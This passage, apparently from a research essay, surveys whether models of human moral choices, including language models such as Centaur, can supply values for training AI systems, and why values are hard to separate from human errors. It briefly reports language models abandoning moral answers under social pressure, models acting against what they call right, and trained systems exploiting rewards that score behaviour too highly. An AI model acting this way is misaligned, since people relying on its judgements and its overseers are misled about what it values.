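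An explanation that appeals to context should also predict something new. A model that needs new weights in every context can't predict choices in one that nobody has studied. In the shock experiment, researchers could add a term for shocks already received, estimate it from the first two rounds, and use it to predict choices in a third.

If a model fails to predict choices in new situations because it has the wrong form, the developer may be able to fit a better one to the answers already collected. If it fails because people's values depend on context, the developer needs answers from every kind of context the system will face, or a tested rule for how the weights change between contexts.

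## Language models fitted to human answers

Language models seem to let researchers skip much of this work. They need no list of features, and they return an answer even for contexts that no questionnaire covered. They also fit large collections of human choices better than the alternatives do. But they are the hardest descriptive models to inspect. The kidney model has eight weights, each with a meaning that researchers can test. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion parameters, and nobody can identify one that represents life years gained. Researchers can't test such parameters for recovery or invariance, so nearly all the evidence has to come from the model's answers.

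### Scenarios with a few words changed

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies. Its ratings correlated at .95 with people's average ratings, which encouraged researchers to discuss replacing human participants with language models.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, repeated the test with 30 of the scenarios and four models, and found that the models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99. Correlations this high were easy to reach because, on average, people rated 16 of the acts clearly ethical and 14 clearly unethical, with little variation within each group. Rating every ethical act +1 and every unethical act −1 would also have produced a correlation of .99.

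The researchers then reworded each scenario, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. In one, they changed "worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners" to say "rightfully" instead. People's average rating, on a scale from −4 to +4, fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's rating fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. In all, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded set.

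| Rater | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | .97 | .46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | .99 | .53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | .99 | .64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | .99 | .61 |

The models handled the new wording less well than the last column suggests. If they had ignored it and repeated their original ratings, those ratings would have correlated with people's new ones at .51 to .56. Responding to the changed words therefore did not improve the two GPT models' correlations, and it improved those of Llama and Centaur by less than .1.

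Some of the new items are very odd. In one, a person closes a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and in another, someone offers to help a neighbour paint his dog. Schröder and colleagues warned both people and models to expect strange items, but people may still have misread some of them. People gave a positive average rating, 1.76, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, probably because many read it as "across". The set also has only 30 items, so a correlation of .61 has a 95% interval of roughly .32 to .80. Because the researchers wrote the items to expose a weakness, the results don't show how often the models would fail on ordinary cases.

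The models are also old, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites. A leading model of late 2026 might well handle the prisoners example correctly. A developer would still need to test it on altered scenarios, because the older models failed on these despite near-perfect agreement on the familiar ones.

### A model trained on ten million choices

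Centaur, the last model in the table, is a language model fitted to human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and called the collection Psych-101. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions, the participant's earlier choices and their outcomes. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

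The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on data from the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, which corresponds to assigning a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made. The equivalent figure was 57% for models that psychologists designed for particular experiments, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

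Binz and colleagues also tested it on experiments outside its training data. Lower scores are better in this table:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, after training on other numbers | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | n/a |

These are harder tests than predicting held-out answers from the same questionnaire. Centaur also did well in six other kinds of experiment, including the Moral Machine, although the training data for Llama, the model Centaur was built from, probably included a good deal of text about that website.

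The comparison slightly favoured Centaur over the specialised models. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit each person separately. Centaur could adapt to a participant because the prompt contained that person's earlier choices. This also explains how it exceeded the estimated ceiling on accuracy in two experiments, since the ceiling was calculated for a model given only the current question.

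### Whether Centaur uses the question

A model can predict someone's next choice from their earlier ones without using the question, because a person who has pressed the same key ten times will probably press it again. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed the task from the prompt and found that Centaur could still beat the specialised models. In other tasks, without the record of past choices, Centaur did worse than those models.

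Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, examined the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer J every time, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of past choices, it beat those models on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the task.

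The instruction to answer J is a weak test. Centaur was trained to predict participants, not to obey instructions, and the rest of the prompt still showed a participant pressing other keys trial after trial. The best prediction was therefore that the participant would keep ignoring the instruction. The result with only past choices is more worrying, because the model had no information about what the person was choosing between. Even so, Centaur predicted best with the original text in all four tasks. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the broader programme "is not refuted" but that the burden of proof had shifted. The Centaur team did not answer the magazine's questions before publication.

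A fuller reply came from other researchers. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments. The table gives the average results for eight of the models, as a share of their original improvement over random guessing:

| Text left in the prompt | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
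| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices, with placeholders such as "a shape" for what people saw | −12% |
| Past choices and a minimal instruction | −26% |

Most of the loss came from hiding what participants had seen and what happened after each choice. Past choices alone were enough in the two tasks Xie and Zhu had studied, but not on average across tasks. This is good evidence that models of this kind do more than continue a pattern of key presses. The evidence is indirect for Centaur, because it is five times the size of the largest model Oh and Gobet trained.

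A model trained on complete prompts may make confident mistakes when half the text is removed, so the negative scores don't prove that past choices contain no useful information. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) avoids this problem by retraining a model on choices alone. It also points out that a repeated choice is ambiguous, since the person may expect a reward, have a habit of repeating choices, or both.

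Oh and Gobet's models also became less reliable on unfamiliar experiments. All fourteen predicted participants in the Psych-101 experiments better than the best model without this training, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in familiar experiments, and consider them untested elsewhere.

### Predicting the next choice and generating a whole run

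Even a model that uses the question may need a person's real choices to keep its predictions accurate. When researchers test next-choice prediction, they give the model everything the participant has done so far and ask it to predict only the next choice. If the model is wrong, the next prompt still contains what the participant actually did. In a simulation, the model generates every choice itself, and each one becomes part of the history for the next.

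Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out more often until trial 50, when the odds reverse. The person keeps choosing the first machine until they notice the change after a few losses, then chooses the second from trial 56 on. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first.

When the model plays by itself, it repeats its own last choice 99% of the time. In 37% of runs it never switches. Its choices don't depend on whether it wins, so it switches within ten trials of the reversal in only about one run in ten. It predicts the person's choices almost perfectly but shows none of the behaviour the experiment was designed to study.

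Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a similar reversal task. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama but adapted less well when it generated complete runs, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict in this task came from a simple learning model, not from people.

They also used human data from the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines either once or six times. With six choices left, people more often try the machine that looks worse, because what they learn can improve their later choices. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, its choices did not show this difference. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task and reported success, because Centaur earned about as many points as people did (an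 average of 54.1, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, and a simulation can match people's average score without reproducing how their choices change as the task goes on.

The third task, which was not in Centaur's training data, was to sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and simulation on this task.

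Developers run into the same problem when they use a language model in place of human raters and leave its earlier verdicts in the prompt. One uncharacteristic verdict can then influence later ones, with no human answer to correct it. A model that rates each case separately avoids this but loses the information about an individual that made Centaur's predictions so good.

### The same verdict with different motives

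A model can also match people's moral judgements on average but differ from them in other answers about the same case. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (September 2026), Wu and Dreher asked people and five language models about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing for treatments that never took place. The physician either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The people and models rated the physician's moral character and possible motives on six-point scales.

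The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated at .90 to .95 with those of 125 people. The next table shows how much the ratings rose when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rater | Moral character | Wish to help others | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
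| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People thought better of the physician who reported the fraud, mainly because they saw reporting it as a duty, but they also suspected that physician of more hostility towards the colleague. Unlike people, every model also rated the physician who reported as keener to help others. In four of the five models, hostility ratings were less strongly linked to character ratings than they were among people.

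The high correlations are again weak evidence, because each comes from only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of .92 even though it rated staying silent and going to the press almost identically (4.09 and 4.08), so it missed a contrast central to the scenario.

The different motives could lead to different judgements in other cases. Suppose the physician reports the fraud to ruin a rival. If hostility affects the model's judgements less than people's, the model will rate the physician too highly, and a system trained on its ratings would learn to excuse spite. Wu and Dreher did not test this directly. They measured correlations between ratings in a single scenario, and many of the models' ratings were close to the top of the scale, which can make a correlation look weaker than it is. Researchers could settle this by stating the motive in the scenario and varying it.

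### Answers where people are split

In the same study, some models' answers varied very little. Each model gave 200 responses to each version, with a different age, gender and student status in each prompt. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave identical average ratings for duty in all 200 responses when the physician reported the fraud to the hospital, and again in all 200 when the physician reported it to the regulator.

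In the prisoner scenario, people's ratings of the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93, which is very large on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings. Some difference is natural, because ten answers from one model are not a sample of ten people. But anyone who used those answers to represent the public would conclude that nearly everybody approved of the campaign.

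Wu and Dreher cite two other findings of this kind. Grizzard and colleagues found that a model's moral ratings could correlate almost perfectly with people's while covering a much narrower range. A comparison of 15 language models with seven large social surveys also found that the models' answers varied too little.

Held-out likelihood reveals this problem, but accuracy doesn't. Suppose 60% of people would give the kidney to patient A. A model that gives A a probability of 60% and another that gives A 99% both predict A and are right 60% of the time. But if a developer fitted a reward model to answers from the second model, the logistic rule would put A ahead by 4.6 points, whereas people's answers imply a lead of 0.4.

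Near-identical answers aren't a sign of a settled view either. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models two-option moral questions, then told them that experts or most people favoured one option. When strong pressure pointed away from the benchmark's answer, GPT-4o-mini abandoned that answer 68% of the time and GPT-4o 13% of the time. Kim and Flanigan emphasise that the models gave in equally often to pressure towards the benchmark's answer. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the models' first answers agreed with the benchmark only about half the time, no better than chance. The study did not put people under the same pressure, so it can't show whether they would have kept their answers.

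### What newer models still get wrong

Leading models have become much more capable since GPT-3.5, but this has not made assistants behave more like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested several families of models on nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions turned into assistants by post-training. The base models predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison.

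The base models improved from one generation to the next, but the gap between them and the assistants widened. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These differences are small, but the trend is unfavorable for anyone who wants to use an assistant in place of people.

Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. Post-training also lowered the models' accuracy, which means it changed some of their most probable answers instead of only raising their confidence in them. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to give correct answers removes some of the biases and shortcuts in human reasoning. Removing them is useful in an assistant, but a model meant to describe human choices has to reproduce them.

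Telling the model whom to imitate did not help much. Adding a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details changed the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. In the whistleblowing study, a 16-year difference in the age given in the prompt shifted ratings by no more than 0.22 points. Extra training on people's choices helped more. Centaur, which was trained this way, predicted new experiments better than its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

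The newer evidence still shows a loss of human variation, a mismatch in motives and a widening gap between assistants and base models. The rewording failures were found in models from 2023 and 2024, and current models may not share them.

### From an opaque model to a readable one

A language model fitted to human answers can be useful even if AI systems aren't trained to match it. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues value the collection of experiments but dispute that Centaur contributes much to a theory of the mind. Binz and colleagues had offered an example of how it might, using an experiment in which people chose between two products after reading positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most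 reliable expert to break ties.

This rule fitted better than the three in the original study, with an AIC of 181.7, but Centaur fitted better still, at 72.5. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the rule did, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert recommended it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mix of counting ratings and trusting the best expert, and the AIC fell to 71.7. The new model is as accurate as Centaur on this task, and it has only two parameters, so researchers can run recovery and invariance tests on them.

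This is the method Agrawal and colleagues used on the Moral Machine, with a ready-made language model in place of a network trained on millions of answers. That change could make the method practical for a survey the size of the kidney study. But Psych-101 contains no moral dilemmas, so researchers would first have to show that Centaur predicts kidney choices better than the additive model does. They would test this using people's answers to questions for which the two models predict different choices.

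## Separating what people value from the mistakes they make

A language model that passed every test so far and predicted all of a person's choices about who should receive a kidney, including future ones, would also predict their careless answers at the end of a long session. If the person slightly favoured whichever patient was listed first, its predictions would show the same bias. An AI system trained to match the model would then favour some patients because of their place on a list, which the person would surely reject.

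In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A model would need the digits to predict those offers perfectly, but a shopping assistant should ignore them. The assistant's developers therefore need to separate what people value from the mistakes they make, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can't do this from observed behaviour alone, however much of it they have.

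### The same choices from opposite values

They treat behaviour as the product of two things. A reward function $R$ says how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner $p$ is the person's way of deciding, biases included, and it turns values into behaviour $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$. Suppose someone always gives the kidney to the patient with more life years to gain. At least three accounts fit:

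| Account | What the person wants | How the person decides | What a system with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | More life years | Picks the best option | Choose the patient with more life years |
| Anti-rational | Fewer life years | Picks the worst option | Choose the patient with fewer life years |
| Habit | Nothing | Always picks more life years, whatever the goal | Treat every choice as equally good |

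The anti-rational account is absurd, but it predicts every choice as well as the rational one does. Better questions helped with the badly designed shock study, but they won't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

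An observer who assumes nothing about the planner has no safe strategy. Suppose a system must choose between two patients, and each choice could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst possible loss is 2, from picking an option worth −1 over one worth 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, in which every strategy has a worst expected loss of at least half the worst possible loss.

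### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the intended account

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can reproduce the behaviour by applying one to the other. That takes very little extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
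2. The three accounts in the table need little more than the behaviour. The habit account adds an instruction to ignore the reward. A rational account can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person would do anyway and 0 to everything else, which implies that the person has never made a mistake. The anti-rational account reverses the signs.
3. The intended account must also specify which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. It would have to say, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect offers for chocolate more than offers for wine. That information isn't in the behaviour, so the intended account is probably more complex.

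The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple formula for separating values from errors. But people's behaviour comes from brains that pursue goals imperfectly. The shortest program for the behaviour might simulate that process, and the intended account could then be barely longer than that program.

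Even so, simplicity would hardly help against the anti-rational account, because reversing both the values and the way of deciding takes only a short instruction. (Short differences can matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so 20 bits would favour one account by about a million to one. But the size of the gap depends on the programming language, and it could favour either account.)

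Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as deciding well. The kidney model already makes one by setting $\beta$ to 1, which assumes that people tend to choose what they value. This has to be assumed because the model would give the same choice probabilities if every weight changed sign and $\beta$ became −1. Hardly anyone would object to the assumption, but it rules out only the anti-rational account, in which people tend to choose against their values. The model still treats every consistent tendency as a value, even when it is a mistake.

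Looking at how someone decides can help, up to a point. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may have judged from the cards that she will win, and want the money. Or she may have judged from Bob's confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him. If Alice's thoughts could be read as a computer program with a variable labelled "chance of winning", that variable would show which explanation is right. Brains have no such labels, so interpreting even a brain scan requires assumptions about what the activity means.

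### Reluctance to act: a bias or a principle

The CNI model's $I$ parameter is meant to capture a general preference for inaction. People also judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants rated the omission as less wrong than the act for 11 of 12 kinds of violation. For euthanasia, they assigned an average prison sentence of 15 months for an act and 10 months for an omission.

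Suppose someone will intervene in an emergency half the time if acting saves three more lives than doing nothing. If $L$ is the number of extra lives saved, and $\beta = 1$, the probability of acting is

$$P(\text{act}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L - 3)}}$$

The three lives could be the value this person places on not interfering, or a bias that distorts the choices of someone who cares only about lives.

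| Extra lives saved by acting | Person acts | System that treats reluctance as a value | System that treats reluctance as a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | Does nothing | Acts |
| 2 | 27% | Does nothing | Acts |
| 4 | 73% | Acts | Acts |

Both interpretations give the probabilities in the second column, and so does any split between them, such as attributing one life to principle and two to bias. Observing more of this person's choices therefore could not show which system to build.

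The case for calling a preference for inaction a bias is strongest when the same person bears both risks. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* describes parents who are reluctant to vaccinate a child even though they know that the disease is the greater danger. The paper argues against treating rule-based judgements as errors, because they defend different values and psychologists should not decide which morality is better. This argument is persuasive when acting means killing one person to save others, since the victim has a claim not to be used, but it is less persuasive for vaccination, where the child has nothing to gain from the parents' inaction.

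Other explanations are not clearly either values or mistakes. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* cites evidence that people blame harmful acts more than omissions mainly because they see acts as more of a cause of the harm. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* suggests that acting carries a greater risk of condemnation or a reputation for unfairness. If people avoid acting because they fear blame, an AI system making the decision has little reason to copy them. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior* adds that people may do nothing because acting takes effort, or because they didn't notice they had a choice.

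Experiments can test some of these explanations. Researchers could require a button press for both options, or let a coin toss decide which option happens by default. If people preferred whichever option the coin made the default, that would look much more like a bias. But someone would still have to judge that the coin toss is morally irrelevant.

The reasons people give for their moral judgements are useful but incomplete evidence of what they value. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, compared the principles that people's judgements followed with the justifications they gave, and found that people could state only some of those principles. We have more reason to count a principle as a value if the person can state and defend it. But a judgement isn't necessarily a mistake just because the person can't state the principle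 behind it, since people also follow many rules of grammar that they can't explain.

### Learning mistakes from tasks with known goals

If researchers know what someone is trying to do, they can see how that person goes wrong, and could then correct for the same errors where the goal is unknown. Mistakes can even help reveal what someone values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver who plans well and merges in the same way whether or not they care about speed, while a short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake on the wrong side. A system that correctly models the short-sightedness could learn the driver's preference from that mistake. A system that wrongly assumes the driver is rational apart from random errors can do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

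*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with 12 simulated decision-makers. One planned perfectly, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisier versions of these. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network used 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how a decision-maker turned rewards into moves, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other examples.

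The researchers scored each inferred reward by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it. The average was 89.5% when the network learned the biases, 79.7% when it assumed noisy rationality, and 67.0% when it assumed perfect rationality. In a second method, the network had no known rewards. It started as an imitation of a perfect planner and then adjusted to the data, and the average score was 85% to 86%, depending on the training procedure.

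Removing that near-rational start produced the most important result. These figures are for the decision-maker who planned perfectly:

| Method | Moves predicted in new grids | Possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Uses an exact, near-rational planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no rational start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

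The best predictor of behaviour had the worst reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It earned 2.6% with all 12 decision-makers, so it had apparently learned nothing about what any of them wanted. The exact planner's reward was nearly perfect, although it predicted few moves correctly, perhaps partly because several moves were often equally good.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the losses from using an approximate neural planner outweighed the gains from learning the biases. That seems too pessimistic given their own results, in which the exact planner averaged only 71.9% across all 12 decision-makers because it failed badly with several of the noisy ones.

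The method will be harder to use for moral choices because it assumes that people decide the same way whether or not the goal is known. Researchers could pay participants to save as many lives as possible in a game and measure how often they failed to act. If their reluctance to act disappeared, it might have been a value that the payment overrode, or people might concentrate better with a clear target. As Chan and colleagues point out, researchers have no independent record of a real person's reward function to check the result against. This is why both teams used simulations.

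### Asking people to think again

Another approach is to show people their own answers and ask which ones they stand by. This should work well for slips, since someone who gave the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Thursday may recognise one answer as careless.

Separating values from mistakes works less well when people really are unsure. For people who haven't yet formed a view, Keswani and colleagues suggest asking more questions before training on the answers. For people who weigh many features in each decision, they suggest training on current preferences while pointing out the inconsistencies. But a person's choices alone don't show which description fits them, or whether they were tired or learning.

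Reflection can also introduce errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions alters how people assess their own values. They also describe a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, then argued for one side. Some participants then contradicted their earlier assessment. Their later view may have been wiser, or the argument may just have been persuasive. Researchers could present the arguments about inaction in random order and see whether people reach the same conclusion regardless of the order. If they do, the conclusion would be a more trustworthy statement of what people value, but treating it as authoritative is another normative assumption.

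### Asking for a judgement instead of a fact

Developers can also ask directly for the kind of judgement the system will make. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives different results from collecting facts and applying a rule to them. The study used four invented codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

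For each code, 20 people labelled each of 2,000 images or comments under each condition. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each feature was present in the object, and the researchers recorded a violation if any feature was present. ("Descriptive" here refers to facts about the object, not predictions of what people will choose.) In the normative condition, people read the rule and said whether the object violated it.

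The factual labels produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two sets of labels differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63.3% of those on which people often disagreed about the facts. Telling people the general purpose of the labels, for example that meals should be healthy, didn't remove the difference.

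Models trained on the factual labels also found too many violations. Using these labels reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.1 points for switching to a larger model.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could harm someone. This is a good reason to ask the normative question if the system will enforce rules. But a normative label still records people's judgements, including the effects of any biases. A dog owner and a neighbour who is afraid of large dogs may disagree about whether the leniency is mercy or a mistake.

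### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

The wording of the question matters just as much when developers use a language model in place of people. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models short cases in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The offence ranged from minor to critical, and the offender ranged from a stranger to a family member. Each case came with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" There were 432 prompts for each question.

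On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked what was right or what they would do, but only about half the time when asked what people do. In a scenario where a best friend had committed a serious burglary, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting it was right because justice outweighs personal ties, but predicted that loyalty would keep people from reporting it.

The models' own decisions don't always match their answers about what is right. The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model. One version answered yes 84% of the time when asked whether reporting was right, 11% when asked whether people would report, and 53% when asked whether it would report. Another answered yes more often when asked whether people would report (75%) than when asked whether reporting was right (58%).

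These are all answers to questions, and a model's actions may differ from its answers. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) points out that a model can call an action wrong as an observer and then take it when placed in the situation.

The study doesn't show whether the predictions about people are accurate. Four annotators judged whether someone *should* report each of 80 cases, and their answers correlated strongly with the predictions. But this check compared predictions of behaviour with judgements of what is right, which the study set out to separate.

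Even if the predictions were accurate, the gap between 90% and 50% would not measure human error. A witness who stays silent about a brother's burglary may be afraid and regret it later, or may believe that family comes first. A developer who trained a system on the models' answers about what is right would treat that loyalty as a mistake without asking any witnesses.

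## How errors in the model grow when it is used as a reward

Even a developer who knows which of a person's choices were mistakes needs a model of how values lead to choices, and that model will be at least slightly wrong. Its errors distort the reward that the developer infers from people's choices, and an AI system then trained on that reward tends to find behavior that the reward scores too highly.

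### How far a wrong model can distort the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of people leads to a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. They measured the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

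A discouraging theorem by Hong and colleagues covers choices on a continuous scale, such as what share of a budget to give a clinic. For any set of observed choices and any limit on the model's error, some pattern of human behaviour keeps the model within that limit but makes the reward's error more than half its maximum possible size. Suppose the only recorded choice gives the clinic the whole budget. The usual model infers that the person favours large shares. But the person might favour small shares and have an irrational attraction to shares extremely close to 100%. That range is so narrow that the person would almost never choose within it, so the usual model's probabilities are nearly all correct. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely because the data would have to consist of choices the person hardly ever makes.

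Their other theorem gives a guarantee, provided that the choice probabilities are "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter makes an option less attractive, raising it further never makes the option more attractive again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

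Here $\theta^*$ denotes the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's real choice probabilities in situation $s$, and $\tilde\pi$ the probabilities the model would give with the true parameters. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the data distinguish one parameter value from another. Halving the divergence halves the upper limit on the squared error.

For example, suppose a model of kidney allocation has a single weight, and patient A is always listed first and leads by one unit on the weighted feature. Based on their true weight alone, a person would choose A 60% of the time, but a slight bias towards the first patient raises this to 65%. A logistic model that ignores the bias infers a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.41, an error of 0.21. The divergence is 0.0053 and $c$ is about 0.23, so the theorem bounds the error at 0.22. On questions that people answer the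 same way 99% of the time, $c$ would be only 0.01, and the bound for the same divergence would be nearly five times as large. If the survey never varied the feature, $c$ would be zero and there would be no bound.

Hong and colleagues checked the relationship with simulated agents and with ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The closer the researchers' model came to how the players flew, the better it inferred where they were trying to land. This is encouraging, but the landing spot was a single number whose true value the researchers knew, whereas the kidney model has eight weights whose true values nobody knows.

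### When a small error reverses a preference

Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions by comparing how each ranks the possible policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

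Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors the standard noisy-choice model tolerates. The person has to behave as the model would predict for some reward close to the true one. A wrong value of $\beta$ is harmless by this standard, because it changes how reliably people follow their ranking but not the ranking itself. (It still matters when a developer averages several people's weights.)

Many other errors are harmful even when they are small. Suppose two kidney patients differ only by one drink a day, and the person choosing between them gives drinks a weight of −0.01. That person picks the heavier drinker 49.75% of the time, compared with 50.25% if the weight were +0.01. A bias of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with the reward has this weakness. Excluding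 tiny rewards doesn't remove it, because a reward function can combine a tiny preference with large terms that affect no decision.

Mistakes about what people believe can be just as serious. Suppose a person thinks an operation succeeds half the time and doesn't mind whether it goes ahead. They may value success at +10 and failure at −10, or the reverse, since both average zero. If the real success rate is 90%, and the developer assumes the person knows this, the developer will conclude that the operation is worth nothing. By the person's own values, it is worth either +8 or −8. Skalse and Abate prove that any mistake about a person's beliefs, or about how steeply they discount the future, can cause an error this serious if the rewards are extreme enough. Developers can avoid most of this problem by using survey questions that state the outcomes and ask for a single choice, but not if they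 infer values from what people do in daily life.

The two papers are consistent with each other. For drink weights of −0.01 and +0.01, the squared error that Hong and colleagues use is 0.0004, which is negligible. If nothing else differs between patients, the distance that Skalse and Abate use is 1, the largest possible. Hong and colleagues also bound the average error and assume that only one reward fits the data best, whereas Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among all rewards. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. The additive logistic model satisfies it if the weights stay within fixed limits and the questions vary every feature independently, but real people's choices may not satisfy it.

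The measure a developer should worry about depends on the system's task. If drinking is one minor consideration among eight, a weight with the wrong sign hardly changes who gets a kidney. But that weight decides nearly every case if the system mostly chooses between patients who differ only in how much they drink.

### Choices read backwards

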